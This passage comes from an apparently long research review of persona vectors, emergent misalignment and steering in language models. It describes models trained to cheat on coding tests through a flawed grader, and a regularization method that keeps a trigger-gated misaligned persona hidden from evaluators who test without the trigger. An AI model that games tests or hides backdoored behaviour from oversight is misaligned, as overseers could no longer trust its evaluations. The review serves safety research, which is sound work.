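Here $B(s)$ is the rate of the behaviour under prompt $s$, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of other prompts, except any that ask for the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of replies under its training prompt and 10% under the others, its narrowness is 50 percentage points. For concise reasoning, the measure is instead the relative reduction in length.

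Before training, they measured how far each prompt's prefix vector was from the default one, as described in the section on extraction. Behaviours trained under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract describes this as a correlation with similarity, but the analysis uses distance.) The rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, were lower, at 0.60 and 0.47, so a few unusual prompts may account for part of the result.

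This result is useful because researchers can calculate the distance before training. Zhao and colleagues recommend using it only to compare prompts, not to forecast how far a particular behaviour will spread. They tested only fixed system prompts, and a context that develops over a long conversation may work differently.

### Does the default persona have a special role?

Ordinary similarity between prompts could produce the same correlation. Suppose a behaviour depends on $Wh$, where $h$ is an activation. A training step under one prompt, with activation $h_{\text{tr}}$, changes the weights by $\Delta W = \eta\, g\, h_{\text{tr}}^{\top}$, where $g$ is the desired change in output and $\eta$ the step size. Under another prompt, with activation $h_o$, the output then changes by

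$$\Delta W h_o = \eta\,(h_{\text{tr}} \cdot h_o)\, g.$$

One possible explanation is that a trained behaviour spreads more to prompts with similar activations, and the default persona has no special role. If the default prompt happens to be near the middle of the test prompts, behaviours trained under prompts close to it would then spread most widely. A test could separate this from the explanation that the default persona is special by checking whether behaviours spread best to the prompts nearest their own training prompt.

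Patching gives a better idea of where the model carries the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues replaced activations in the trained models with those from the original model, either at the system prompt and the marker before the user's message, or at the template tokens that open the assistant's reply. Goblin mentions that appeared mainly under one prompt depended mostly on the system-prompt positions. When the model had learned them under "You are a helpful assistant", they spread widely and depended mostly on the assistant's template tokens. Cheating also depended more on the assistant's template tokens in most models, but it depended more on the system-prompt positions when the behaviour was narrower.

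A narrow behaviour seems to depend on the model attending back to the system prompt, much as Xu found for prompted personas. A vector taken just before the reply should therefore capture a broadly trained persona better than a narrow one.

### Training in two stages

Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance to test whether narrowness would also change. In one experiment, they trained a model on a behaviour with no system prompt and then trained it further under another prompt. Later behaviours became less narrow. When both stages taught the same behaviour, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8 percentage points for goblin mentions and from 51.0 to 5.8 for cheating.

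These large drops are partly misleading because the first stage had already taught the behaviour under every prompt. The table shows how often the behaviour appeared under prompts other than the one used in the second stage.

| Behaviour | First stage only | Second stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goblin mentions | 46.4% | 0.4% | 68.0% |
| Agreeing with wrong answers | 52.3% | 46.1% | 70.8% |
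| Cheating on coding tests | 64.5% | 27.0% | 71.0% |

The second stage raised goblin mentions under other prompts by 22 points, although on its own it had almost no effect there. It raised cheating by less than 7 points, so most of the spread in cheating came from the first stage. The cases with two different behaviours are more informative. For instance, when training on goblins came first, the narrowness of agreement with wrong answers fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

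In a more direct experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the model under a non-default prompt to reproduce its own default replies to 8,000 web texts. They then taught it the target behaviours under the same prompt. Narrowness fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behaviour. The next table shows results for the prompt describing a nerdy, playful mentor, including controls in which the model first learned to imitate a different persona.

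| Earlier training | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: wrong answers | Narrowness: cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor imitates angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Mentor imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

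Imitating the default persona made cheating and agreement with wrong answers spread much more widely, which supports the Persona Hierarchy Model. Goblin mentions are harder to explain, because the distance fell by 94% but their narrowness fell by only 17%, or about 11 points. That drop is not much larger than the changes in the last row, where two unrelated prompts hardly changed the distance but shifted the narrowness of the other two behaviours by 7 to 9 points in opposite directions.

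The model can learn to distinguish two prompts even when their prefix vectors are nearly identical, because the words of the mentor prompt remain in the context and the model can link goblins to them directly. This seriously limits the vector's use as a summary of the training context.

### Keeping the default persona fixed

If changes to the default persona make a behaviour spread, preventing those changes should keep it contained. Zhao and colleagues call their method persona-preserving regularization. It adds a penalty to the training objective whenever the model's replies under the default prompt move away from those of the original model $f_0$:

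$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\big\Vert\, f_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\bigr),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model in training and $s_\emptyset$ is the default prompt. When Qwen learned to mention goblins under "You are a helpful assistant", the penalty cut the rate under other prompts from 39.4 to 4.5%. The rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0 to 61.0%.

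The same method could help someone hide a harmful persona. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice with a trigger, such as a particular date, in the system prompt. Without the penalty, 28 to 49% of the model's replies were misaligned even when the trigger was absent, depending on which trigger was used in training. With the penalty, this fell to between 2 and 5%, while misalignment with the trigger stayed near 60% or higher. Someone testing such a model without the trigger would see far less misalignment.

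They also used a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B solved coding problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any solution that came with a test function that ran without errors, even if the model had written that function itself and it tested nothing. The table shows accuracy under a prompt describing an expert Python programmer, and the range of cheating rates under four prompts, including that one. All the trained models used the programmer prompt during training, except the one whose training prompt permitted cheating.

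| Training method | Accuracy | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 42–55% |
| Standard method with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| Training under a prompt that permits cheating | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| Persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but the new method kept more of the gain in accuracy. This 3.5-point advantage is uncertain, given standard deviations of 1.8 and 3.8 points.

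The method compares probabilities of text and uses no persona vector. Its success suggests that preserving default behaviour limits what a model learns elsewhere, but it doesn't show that a vector captures that behaviour. It is unclear why the penalty stopped cheating under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to discover the exploit, so there was little cheating for the reward to reinforce.

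### Predicting the spread from one domain to another

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe or sycophantic advice on one subject, then measured how often the same fault appeared in advice on other subjects. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings so that the models learned the behaviour to different degrees.

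The rates in the trained and untrained subjects followed approximately a straight line after a probit transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For example, with $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a rate of 50% in the trained subject predicts 31% in the other, and 90% predicts 61%. Each pair of subjects has its own line, which different models largely share.

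A single persona direction would produce such a line. Suppose training moves a model a distance $t$ along one direction, and the rate of unsafe advice on subject $d$ is $p_d = \Phi(a_d + b_d t)$. Eliminating $t$ from the equations for two subjects gives a straight line with slope

$$\beta = \frac{b_{\text{other}}}{b_{\text{trained}}}.$$

But the line is only weak evidence for such a direction, because earlier work found similar lines for accuracy in classification tasks, which don't obviously involve personas.

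The lines also predicted new models less reliably than they fitted the models used to draw them. Fits to all five models explained at least 90% of the variance in the 14 pairs of subjects shown in the main results. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model and predicted its rates from the others, the median was 94% for sycophancy but 67% for unsafe advice. In one comparison, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

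Changing the weight decay or using low-rank adapters hardly changed the slope for unsafe advice. These settings reduced the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less. The choice of layers had a larger effect. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on bad medical advice, the slope for home-repair advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of subjects and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever group of layers they trained.

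If every training run moved the language model along the same direction, the slope would depend only on the subjects, so the simple model above can't explain why it also depends on which layers are trained. Training at different depths must change the language model in different ways, even when it produces a similar rate of bad medical advice.

Steering didn't reproduce the effect either. Mukherjee and colleagues computed a vector from a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B, using the same mean-difference method as Soligo and colleagues, and added it to the original model at one layer at a time. Steering at the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The comparison is imperfect because the slopes were noisy where steering had little effect. Still, a vector that makes the original model give the same kind of bad advice doesn't necessarily spread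 it to other subjects as training does.

### Does training shift every persona in the same way?

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment might also damage a model's ability to play other characters. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models answer a questionnaire about moral values as each of 100 personas, ten times per question. They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on either insecure or secure code.

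Training on insecure code made the answers more extreme. GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19% of the time before training, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Personas also answered less consistently when asked the same question again. Measured consistency fell by 75% on average with insecure code and by 60% with secure code, so harmful content explains only part of the loss. General knowledge showed no clear decline.

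To look for a corresponding change inside the model, Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3-235B prompts for 1,000 personas and recorded the activation at the final prompt token. They then calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between personas occupy:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. Two components with variances of 4 and 4 give a ratio of 2, while variances of 7 and 1 give 1.28.

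The participation ratio helps test whether one vector can represent the effect of a training run. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every persona's activation, all 1,000 points would move together and the ratio would stay the same. A change in the ratio means that training moved some personas differently from others.

Averaged over all 94 layers, the ratio fell by only 0.52 percentage points more after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code. The difference was clearest at the final layer, where it was about 7 points. Insecure code had lowered the ratio there by 10.5% from the original model.

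These numbers rule out an identical shift for every persona at the final layer, but they are weak evidence of collapse. Each kind of code had only one training run, so another pair of runs might differ by as much. Qwen3-235B was also a poor choice for this comparison because both runs damaged it. Its coherence score on open-ended answers fell from 98.8 out of 100 to 45.6 after training on secure code and 51.2 after training on insecure code.

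The small average change doesn't show that one vector is enough either, because the participation ratio also stays the same if training rotates the whole arrangement of personas or swaps their positions. A more direct test would subtract each persona's activation before training from its activation after training and calculate $\rho$, the share of the squared change that the mean difference accounts for.

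## Do prompts, examples and fine-tuning produce the same internal persona?

A model may speak as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, because a system prompt instructs it to, because its context contains facts about his life, or because a developer fine-tuned it on such facts. Researchers usually build persona vectors from prompts, which are easy to write. A monitor based on such a vector will detect a villainous persona that emerged from training only if the model represents prompted and trained personas similarly enough.

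"The same persona" could mean that the model behaves similarly across many questions, however it acquired the character. It could also mean that the vectors extracted from each version point in similar directions. A stricter meaning is that the vectors are interchangeable, so that a vector from a model prompted to play Voldemort can create the character in an ordinary model or remove it from one fine-tuned to play him.

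Chen and colleagues found that prompts, examples and fine-tuning shift activations along the same trait directions, but the full shifts can still differ. Suppose a prompt shifts the activations by $(3, 4, 0)$ and fine-tuning shifts them by $(3, 0, 4)$. Both move 3 units along the trait direction $(1, 0, 0)$, so a monitor that measures only that direction would give the same reading. The cosine similarity between the two shifts is only $9/25 = 0.36$, so they could still fail a test that compares the full shifts.

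Cosines also depend on the scale of each coordinate. The vectors $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$ have a cosine of 0.6. If activations generally vary four times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, dividing by that variation, a correction called whitening, gives $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$, which have a cosine of −0.6. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compared a persona direction between a base model and its instruction-tuned version and found a raw cosine of about 0.80 and a whitened cosine of about 0.31.

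### Four ways to turn GPT-4.1 into Voldemort

*Personascope* (Berczi, Kim et al., 2026) tested whether prompts, examples and fine-tuning produce the same behaviour. It gave GPT-4.1 a Voldemort persona separately with a two-sentence system prompt, with 32 in-context examples, and with fine-tuning. It also fine-tuned a gated version, in which the persona appears only when the prompt contains certain tags.

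All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, but they answered differently when the researchers asked how a leader can silence critical journalists. The version with examples in its context refused. The gated version suggested restrictive media laws, and the plain fine-tuned version suggested finding compromising material. The prompted version gave similarly harmful advice in Voldemort's voice.

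GPT-4.1 also judged the full 30-item test. Two scores from 0 to 1 summarise the results. Persona-adoption depth combines five measures of identity, such as whether the model stays in character when asked to step out of its role. Value drift combines six measures, most of which concern misaligned answers and refusals of harmful requests.

| How GPT-4.1 became Voldemort | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
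|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Gated fine-tuning, with tags | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same replies, depth changed by at most 0.01 and value drift by at most 0.06.

The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the choice between prompting and training. Four prompts with an instruction to stay in character gave a value drift between 0.56 and 0.66. "You are Lord Voldemort" alone gave 0.18, although depth was still 0.85. The examples were biographical facts, with no instruction to answer every question as Voldemort would. Part of the difference between the rows may therefore come from the content the model was given rather than from the use of prompts, examples or fine-tuning.

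The four versions in the table could share one internal persona at different strengths. If depth and value drift both rise with strength, the versions should rank in the same order on both measures, and they do, with one tie. The short prompt doesn't fit this order, because it produced a deeper persona than plain fine-tuning but less than half the value drift. A difference in strength alone can't explain that, unless fine-tuning also changed how strongly the persona affects the model's answers. Behavioural scores can't distinguish between these explanations, and Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-4.1, whose activations OpenAI doesn't make available.

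They also tested Stalin, Darth Vader and Marie Curie personas, using prompts and examples on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B. Under a system prompt, persona-adoption depth was 0.96 in Llama but 0.35 in Claude. The Curie persona was adopted deeply with almost no value drift. This is unsurprising because the score measures only drift towards harm, so it would miss a change that made Curie kinder or more stubborn.

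The most surprising claim is that a short prompt can produce at least as deep a persona as fine-tuning. A commenter on the post doubted it, citing a paper in which the two methods differ considerably on adversarial prompts. The test is also sensitive to phrasing: the gated model scored 0.80 on one leading question about the persona's relationship to the assistant, but 0 on an open version of the same question. Berczi and colleagues use the open versions for their main results, but most configurations had only eight samples per question.

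### Misalignment from examples alone

Examples had little effect on GPT-4.1's values, but they can have a large effect on other models. In an earlier post by the same team, *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler when given 5 to 10 harmless facts about his life. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. Fine-tuning on such facts can produce a similar change.

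Afonin and colleagues found that a few examples of narrow bad behaviour in the context change a model's answers to unrelated questions, an in-context counterpart to emergent misalignment. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated which feature of the context is responsible. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of harmful advice, presented either as the assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, and asked it 64 general questions.

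Risky financial advice led to misaligned answers 30.0 percentage points more often when it appeared as the assistant's answers than when the same advice appeared word for word in documents. For dangerous sports advice, the difference was 31.6 points. The documents led to misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The gap remained when Liu and colleagues excluded questions related to money, physical danger, medicine or crime. An instruction to continue the style and attitude of the documents raised misalignment from 0 to 68%, so the model seems to adopt the behaviour only when something presents the advice as behaviour to imitate.

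This fits the parallel with fine-tuning. In the usual emergent misalignment experiments, training makes bad advice more probable as the assistant's own answer, so it resembles the demonstrations more than the documents. But Liu and colleagues found no gap in several other models, which limits the parallel. They also measured only behaviour, and two methods can cause similar misbehaviour through different computations.

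### Instructions and demonstrations use mostly different attention heads

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for such differences. They studied about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, which a prompt can describe or demonstrate. They built one function vector from instructions and another from examples with a version of Todd and colleagues' method, using the 20 most influential attention heads for each.

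The instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, with no instruction in the prompt. But instructions and demonstrations shared only 7 of the 20 heads in the two Llama-3.2-3B models, and 4 of 20 in the two Llama-3.1-8B models.

The overlap of four heads is small, but it is almost certainly not due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share only $20 \times 20/1024$, or about 0.4, on average.

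The overlap is also uneven. Davidson and colleagues built vectors from the activations, recorded on demonstrations, of heads they had found with instructions. These vectors mostly worked better than those built the other way around, from the activations on instructions of heads found with demonstrations. This suggests that the heads used to follow instructions also help a little with demonstrations, while the main heads for demonstrations contribute less to following instructions.

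Two heads can write the same vector into the residual stream, so different heads don't necessarily mean different representations. In the heads that instructions and demonstrations shared, activations became more alike in later layers, which would fit the two methods converging on a similar representation. But instruction vectors worked poorly in prompts with mislabelled examples, where demonstration vectors do well. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which Davidson and colleagues take as evidence that the two carry different information. For some models, though, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both.

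Fine-tuned models may have more in common with one another. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads in several misaligned models and found that three of the top five were the same in every model. I hesitate to compare three of five with four of twenty, since the tasks and rankings differ. The paper also distinguishes finding a head in the same place from showing that it does the same job.

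### Examples and fine-tuning leave different activations

*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared in-context examples with fine-tuning on the same examples, using Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. At each output token, it measured the cosine similarity between the attention outputs of the original model with examples in its context and those of the fine-tuned model without them. The outputs were least similar in the middle layers, where most researchers extract persona vectors.

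Some difference in activations is inevitable, because only the model with examples in its prompt can attend to them. The activations may also differ partly because the fine-tuned model learned the task less well. Qwen3-4B-Base classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly 85.4% of the time with four examples in its prompt, but only 65.2% of the time after fine-tuning on four examples.

Mishra and colleagues then trained models to reproduce the in-context activations. First, the original model answers question $i$ with examples in its context, which gives the attention outputs $A^i_{\text{ICL}}$. The model in training then processes the same answer without the examples, which gives $A^i$. Training reduces the squared difference between them:

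$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \lVert A^i - A^i_{\text{ICL}} \rVert^2.$$

Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers can follow. These are accuracies for Qwen3-4B-Base with four examples:

| Task | Examples in context | Fine-tuning only | Alignment only | Alignment, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 85.4% | 65.2% | 82.7% | 90.4% |
| True-or-false reasoning | 66.0% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 62.4% |
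| School mathematics | 76.4% | 70.9% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| Science questions, written answers | 37.5% | 35.0% | 6.9% | 40.8% |

Alignment alone recovered most of the benefit of the examples on the first three tasks. The weights can therefore reproduce much of the examples' effect, even though ordinary fine-tuning produces a different internal state. Models with more similar activations also tended to be better calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

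The last row shows that similar activations do not guarantee similar behaviour. With alignment alone, accuracy was 6.9%, below the 15.4% of the untrained model without examples. The scores varied widely between training runs, and answers had to match the expected text exactly, so small formatting errors may explain some of the low accuracy.

Mishra and colleagues also compared the weight changes. If $U_1$ and $U_2$ contain the main directions of two changes, with $r$ directions each, their overlap is

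$$\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_1^{\top} U_2 \rVert_F^2,$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ordinary fine-tuning had almost no overlap with alignment. The overlap between alignment alone and alignment followed by fine-tuning was about 39%, but the second of these models starts from the weights of the first. A comparison between two ordinary fine-tuning runs with different random seeds would show whether near-zero overlap is unusual.

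None of these tasks asks a model to play a character, so the size of the difference may not carry over to personas.

### Examples and steering as shifts of one belief

A more unified account comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat a persona as a hypothesis to which the model gives some probability. Each example in the context adds evidence for that hypothesis, while steering changes how probable it was to begin with. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the persona, $N$ the number of examples and $m$ the steering strength, their model is

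$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting log odds, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of steering. The last term is the evidence from the examples. If $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, each new example adds less evidence than the one before.

For a made-up case, let $a = 3$, $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. With four examples and no steering, the log odds are $-6 + 1.5 \times 2 = -3$, so the model gives the persona's answer about 5% of the time. Adding one unit of steering raises the log odds to 0 and the probability to 50%. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

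$$N^{*}(m) = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

In this case, the persona takes over after 16 examples without steering, after 4 with one unit of steering towards the persona, and after 36 with one unit away from it. A small amount of steering can therefore have little effect in a short context but a large effect in a longer one already close to the threshold.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model on five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. After seeing up to 128 examples of answers in character, Llama-3.1-8B answered yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. The researchers fitted the four parameters separately for each persona and predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fit. Predicted and observed probabilities correlated at 0.98, though much of the data lies close to 100%, which helps such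 a correlation. Predicting the takeover points is a harder test, and the correlations there were 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

The formula fails under strong steering, when the answers drift back to 50%. In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. All the persona questions had two possible answers, so the fit is weak evidence of how examples and steering would combine over a long reply.

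It also doesn't show that examples and steering act on the same internal representation. Two perpendicular vectors can each raise the log odds by 2 and together raise them by 4, as the formula requires.

Bigelow and colleagues have some evidence that the vectors differ. When they recomputed the psychopathy vector from prompts that already contained examples, its cosine similarity to the original vector dropped abruptly after the first example. The new vectors also steered the model less effectively than the original when scaled to the same length. The researchers have no explanation for this. The direction that makes a model more psychopathic may therefore depend on what is already in the context.

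The formula has no term for fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only changed how probable the persona was before the examples, it would affect only $b$. Nobody seems to have tested this, although the test would mostly require repeating the fit on a fine-tuned model.

### Moving vectors from one source to another

Even within a single model, the kind of text that researchers use to extract a vector matters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted vectors for the same traits from descriptions, dialogues and narration. The cosines between them were below 0.5. The paper then steered Apertus-8B with each vector on all three kinds of text. The table gives the average steering effects:

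| Source of the vector | Effect on descriptions | Effect on dialogues | Effect on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 25.9 | 14.5 | 14.8 |
| Dialogues | 12.7 | 18.6 | 5.3 |
| Narration | 23.0 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

If $E_{ij}$ is the effect of a vector from source $i$ on text of kind $j$, its transfer is

$$T_{ij} = \frac{E_{ij}}{E_{jj}}.$$

Narration vectors have 89% of the effect that description vectors have on descriptions (23.0 versus 25.9). Dialogue vectors have only 25% of the effect that narration vectors have on narration. These averages have standard deviations of 17 to 32, so the exact ratios are unreliable, but vectors with a fairly low cosine similarity can evidently still produce much of the same effect.

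*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) partly tests this for fine-tuning. It extracted an honesty vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B and used it to steer a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Fine-tuning had lowered the model's honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%, and two steering methods raised it to 79.4% and 74.6%. Misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2% and 20.8%, still far above the original model's 0%.

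The result shows that the honesty direction remained usable after fine-tuning, but it doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning did not rotate it. A vector 45 degrees away from the best direction still moves the activations 71% as far along it. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the reverse transfer, using a vector from a fine-tuned model to get unsafe advice from the original model. Vectors can therefore transfer from a model to its fine-tuned version and from the fine-tuned version to the original, though these experiments involved different traits.

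Direct comparisons show less similarity. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) looked for directions that distinguish Qwen2.5-7B from a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The direction most closely tied to the fine-tuned model's misalignment had cosine similarities of only about 0.17 with persona vectors built by Chen and colleagues' method. This is more overlap than chance would produce, since random directions in that model would typically have a cosine near 0.017, but only about 3% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

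Fine-tuned personas also differ from one another, which makes this number harder to interpret. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the two most similar directions, from training on insecure code and on bad medical advice, overlapped by only 0.27. If two training runs can differ that much, a low cosine between a prompted and a trained persona may not be due to the difference between prompting and training.

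### An experiment that would decide the question

No published study appears to have extracted one persona's vector from prompts, examples and fine-tuning in the same model and tested whether the vectors are interchangeable. An experiment to settle the matter could go like this:

1. Choose an open-weight model and several personas, some of them harmless. Use the same question-and-answer pairs as in-context examples and as training data, and write a system prompt that conveys the same facts and manner.
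2. Adjust the number of examples, the wording of the prompt and the length of training until all the versions behave alike on a broad test such as that of Berczi and colleagues. Without this step, a difference between vectors could merely reflect a weaker persona.
3. Give every version the same questions followed by the same reply text, and subtract the activations of the original model without a persona. Do this at the last prompt token and at the reply tokens, for every layer.
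4. Repeat the procedure with a reworded prompt, new examples and another training run. The cosines between these repeats show how much similarity one could reasonably expect.
5. Add each vector to the original model, and subtract each vector from every persona version. Calculate the transfer $T_{ij}$ for all the pairs, with random vectors of the same length as a control.

If transfer is close to 1 and the cosines between methods match those between repeats, the three methods produce the same persona for most practical purposes. High transfer with lower cosines would suggest that the methods share part of the representation and that each adds something different. The shared part would be enough for steering, but a monitor might miss the additions. If a vector works only on the version it came from, developers would need separate vectors for prompted and trained personas.

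The position of the subtraction also matters. When the persona comes from a prompt or examples, later tokens can recover it by attending back to that text, as Xu found. Subtracting a vector only at the last prompt token could therefore fail to remove the persona in those two versions but succeed in the fine-tuned one, even if all three personas were identical. Subtracting the vector at every reply token would make the comparison fairer.

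## Stress tests: where the vectors stop working

Researchers usually extract a trait vector while the model is in its default persona and then test the vector on similar prompts. But a monitor that uses the vector has to work in less familiar conditions, especially when the model has stopped behaving like the assistant its developers trained.

### The same trait under another persona

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, an ICML paper, has models take on other personas and extracts the same trait vectors again under each one. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed materially with the persona. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and they coincided with differences in the effects of steering and in how well probes worked.

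It is unsurprising that a trait's vector changes somewhat between personas, because characters express the same trait differently. An assertive drill sergeant shouts, while an assertive nurse calmly repeats herself, so subtracting each character's timid replies from their assertive ones leaves shouting in one vector and calm repetition in the other. But the paper concludes that probes and steering vectors may get worse as a model moves away from its default persona, which is when a monitor matters most.

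A monitor can fail even if the direction stays the same. Suppose that in the default persona, replies with a trait project to 5 and replies without it to 0, so a developer sets an alarm at 2.5. If another persona raises every projection by 3, its replies without the trait project to 3 and set off the alarm. The projections still separate the two kinds of reply within each persona, so a test based on correlation within each persona would miss the problem.

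Gilg and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their preference probe, trained on the default persona, also predicted and steered the choices of other personas. But their prediction results are correlations, and their steering results leave room for sizeable differences. In the six other personas, steering moved the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95% on average, against 1% to 99% in the default one. The ranges look alike, but the ratio of the effects in log odds is

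$$\frac{\ln(0.95/0.05)}{\ln(0.99/0.01)} \approx \frac{2.94}{4.60} \approx 0.64,$$

so the vector had roughly two-thirds of its original effect. This is only approximate because it uses rounded averages.

The two papers also study different kinds of vector. The preference vector can keep the same role across personas while its effects on behaviour change. Steering with it made the evil persona more evil but did not measurably change how evil the default persona was. A trait vector comes from behaviour, so it includes those effects and should vary more between personas.

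Personas created by training may be a harder test than prompted ones. Gilg and colleagues' result also held for characters fine-tuned into Llama 3.1 8B. However, *When role playing do models believe what they say* reports that emergent misalignment broadly shifts a model's representation of truth, while prompting the model to play historical figures mostly did not.

### One direction, four tasks

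Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, constructed a counterexample to each of two expectations about trait vectors: that adding more of a vector strengthens the trait, and that adding two vectors produces both traits. These expectations come from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in activation space.

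In one experiment, he trained a single vector $v$ to steer the model toward a different task at each of four strengths. Adding $\alpha_1 v$ steers it toward one task alone, such as writing in a negative tone, and $\alpha_2 v$, $\alpha_3 v$ and $\alpha_4 v$ do the same for the other three. In the other experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer well toward their own task, but whose sum steers toward a third, unrelated task.

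A small network shows how strength can select a task. Let three neurons read the same direction, with thresholds at 1, 2 and 3, and combine their outputs as

$$g(\alpha) = \max(0, \alpha - 1) - 2\max(0, \alpha - 2) + \max(0, \alpha - 3).$$

This is zero up to a strength of 1, rises to 1 at a strength of 2, falls back to zero at 3 and stays there. Four such groups of neurons with different thresholds would switch between four behaviours as the strength increases. A language model has enough neurons that training could plausibly find a direction with this property, even if the model never uses that direction itself.

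Mean differences may behave better than Hewitt's vectors for two reasons. First, researchers don't optimize them for their effect. Once the prompts and the layer are chosen, subtraction gives only one vector, whereas gradient descent can search thousands of dimensions for an unusual one. Second, a mean difference connects two regions where the model's activations occur, so a moderate step from one towards the other is less likely to produce activations unlike any from training.

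Linear behaviour at low strengths doesn't settle the matter, though. If $f$ is any smooth function of the activation, then for small $\alpha$

$$f(h + \alpha v) \approx f(h) + \alpha\, \nabla f(h) \cdot v.$$

This holds for every direction, including Hewitt's, so a steady increase over a short range is not evidence that the direction represents a concept.

Hewitt disagrees that mean differences are more natural than trained vectors. He argues that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better while preserving text quality. He asks anyone who considers the distinction crucial to define it formally. That request is reasonable, but the question is also empirical, and the evidence is mixed. In *PERSONA*, sums of mean-difference vectors had the expected effects. *The Steerable Self* compared ways of steering Big Five traits in small Llama models. Adding an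 activation vector gave the most consistent response in both directions, while steering with a probe's direction was unreliable.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reports less encouraging results for adding vectors. It steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of 19 general traits, such as sarcasm, assertiveness and optimism. A pair is constructive if both traits score at least 50 out of 100 and neither falls more than 20 points below its highest score alone. It is destructive if both fall by more than 20 points, and dominant if one remains strong while the other falls. In the table, "natural" traits are those the model already shows strongly without steering, and "steerable" traits are those that steering brings out.

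| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
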